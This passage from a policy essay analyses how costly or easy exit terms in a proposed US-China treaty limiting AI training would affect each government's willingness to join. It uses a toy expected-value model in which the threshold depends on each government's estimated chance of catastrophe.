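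This complicates the usual prediction that a rising China would resist costly exit. The surrender terms would take more from the United States than from China. They would also protect China against a US withdrawal, the departure it has most reason to fear, since the United States has left several major agreements since 2002. Chinese officials might welcome Article XV if they believed that anyone could enforce it. But only China would be strong enough to try, and it would have to threaten a nuclear-armed United States to make it hand over its data centres. Because enforcement would be so difficult, Beijing might prefer limits on chips from the start to a penalty for leaving.

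American officials, by contrast, would be accepting a larger penalty under the same terms in return for protection against a smaller Chinese stockpile. Based on computing power alone, the Scher exit terms look more likely to discourage the United States, and Finke's look more likely to worry China.

### Who expects to gain ground

A state that expects to become stronger wants to be able to leave a treaty and renegotiate, and both the United States and China currently seem to expect to become stronger. Trump has promised to keep the American lead. Chinese firms are closing the gap in models, and Chinese commentators think American restrictions will only push their country toward self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026).

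The Scher draft would disappoint the United States more than it would China. Its ban on large training runs applies equally to both countries, so the American lead in building new models would lose most of its value as soon as the treaty took effect. China would give up its chance of winning the race but would no longer risk losing it. The two countries would not be fully equal, because American companies would still have more chips for running existing AI. Even so, equal limits on training are far better for Beijing than the three-way nuclear freeze it has refused to discuss.

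Under the Scher draft, the United States would give up the most by joining, because it would set aside its lead in AI. The exit terms would then prevent it from recovering that lead. An American president might agree to set the lead aside but refuse to lose it permanently, because the country's right to leave with its chips would protect it if China cheated.

Finke's five-year term would also worry American officials because a cap on training would not stop China from building chip factories, and five years might be enough for it to catch up in hardware. Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving models under the cap, and the country with the better researchers would benefit. Washington might therefore want a shorter agreement or an even easier exit, while Beijing might be happy with the five years but nervous about the four months.

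### How belief in catastrophe changes the answer

All of this assumes that a country could win the race. Finke suggests that governments would care less about sovereignty if they believed more strongly in large-scale AI risk, and points to nuclear weapons as a precedent. John F. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. In the same decade, governments agreed to let international inspectors into their nuclear plants, though they had never before given an outside body access on that scale.

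Another invented example shows how belief in catastrophe and exit terms interact. Suppose an AI race is worth 50 to the leading country if it goes safely and −950 if it ends in catastrophe. If the government puts the chance of catastrophe at c, the race is worth:

R = 50 × (1 − c) − 950 × c = 50 − 1,000c

Staying out of the treaty means a certain race, which is worth R. A treaty that holds is worth zero. A treaty with easy exit has a 30% chance of collapsing into a race, so it is worth 0.3 × R. A treaty with costly exit has only a 10% chance of collapsing but carries an expected exit cost of 20, so it is worth 0.1 × R − 20. The only difference for the trailing country is that a safe race is worth 10 instead of 50.

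| The government... | Leading country | Trailing country |
|---|---|---|
| joins a treaty with easy exit if c is above | 5% | 1% |
| joins a treaty with costly exit if c is above | 7.2% | 3.4% |
| prefers costly exit if c is above | 15% | 11.5% |

A leading country that put the chance of catastrophe at 2% would stay out of both treaties. At 6%, it would join only the one with easy exit, and only in this narrow range do the exit terms determine whether it joins. At 10%, it would join either but argue for easy exit. At 20%, it would want costly exit terms because its greatest fear would be that its partner might leave.

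The range is narrow partly because the exit cost in the example is low. If the expected cost were 100 instead of 20, the leading country would join the stricter treaty only above about 16%. The Scher terms could easily cost the United States that much, given what it would have to give up. In that case, a president who accepted the 10% figure that MIRI often cites would sign a treaty with easy exit but refuse one with Article XV.

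Finke assumes that governments negotiating an AI agreement would fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war, and notes that leading figures from both countries signed a 2023 statement comparing the two dangers. But the signers were scientists and executives, and a president who mocks such warnings seems far less worried about AI than Kennedy was about nuclear war. The Chinese foreign ministry's talk of fear-mongering also suggests less fear than Finke assumes. Still, governments sometimes sound calmer in public than they are in private, and Bessent is unlikely to have put uncontrollable AI agents on the agenda if he thought the danger was imaginary.

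If official statements are a fair guide, both governments would now reject either design in the example, so softening Article XV would not bring them in this year. It could matter if a serious accident or an alarming test result raised one government's estimate of the risk to 6% or 10%. The other government's estimate might not rise as far, and the exit terms would then have to suit the less worried government.
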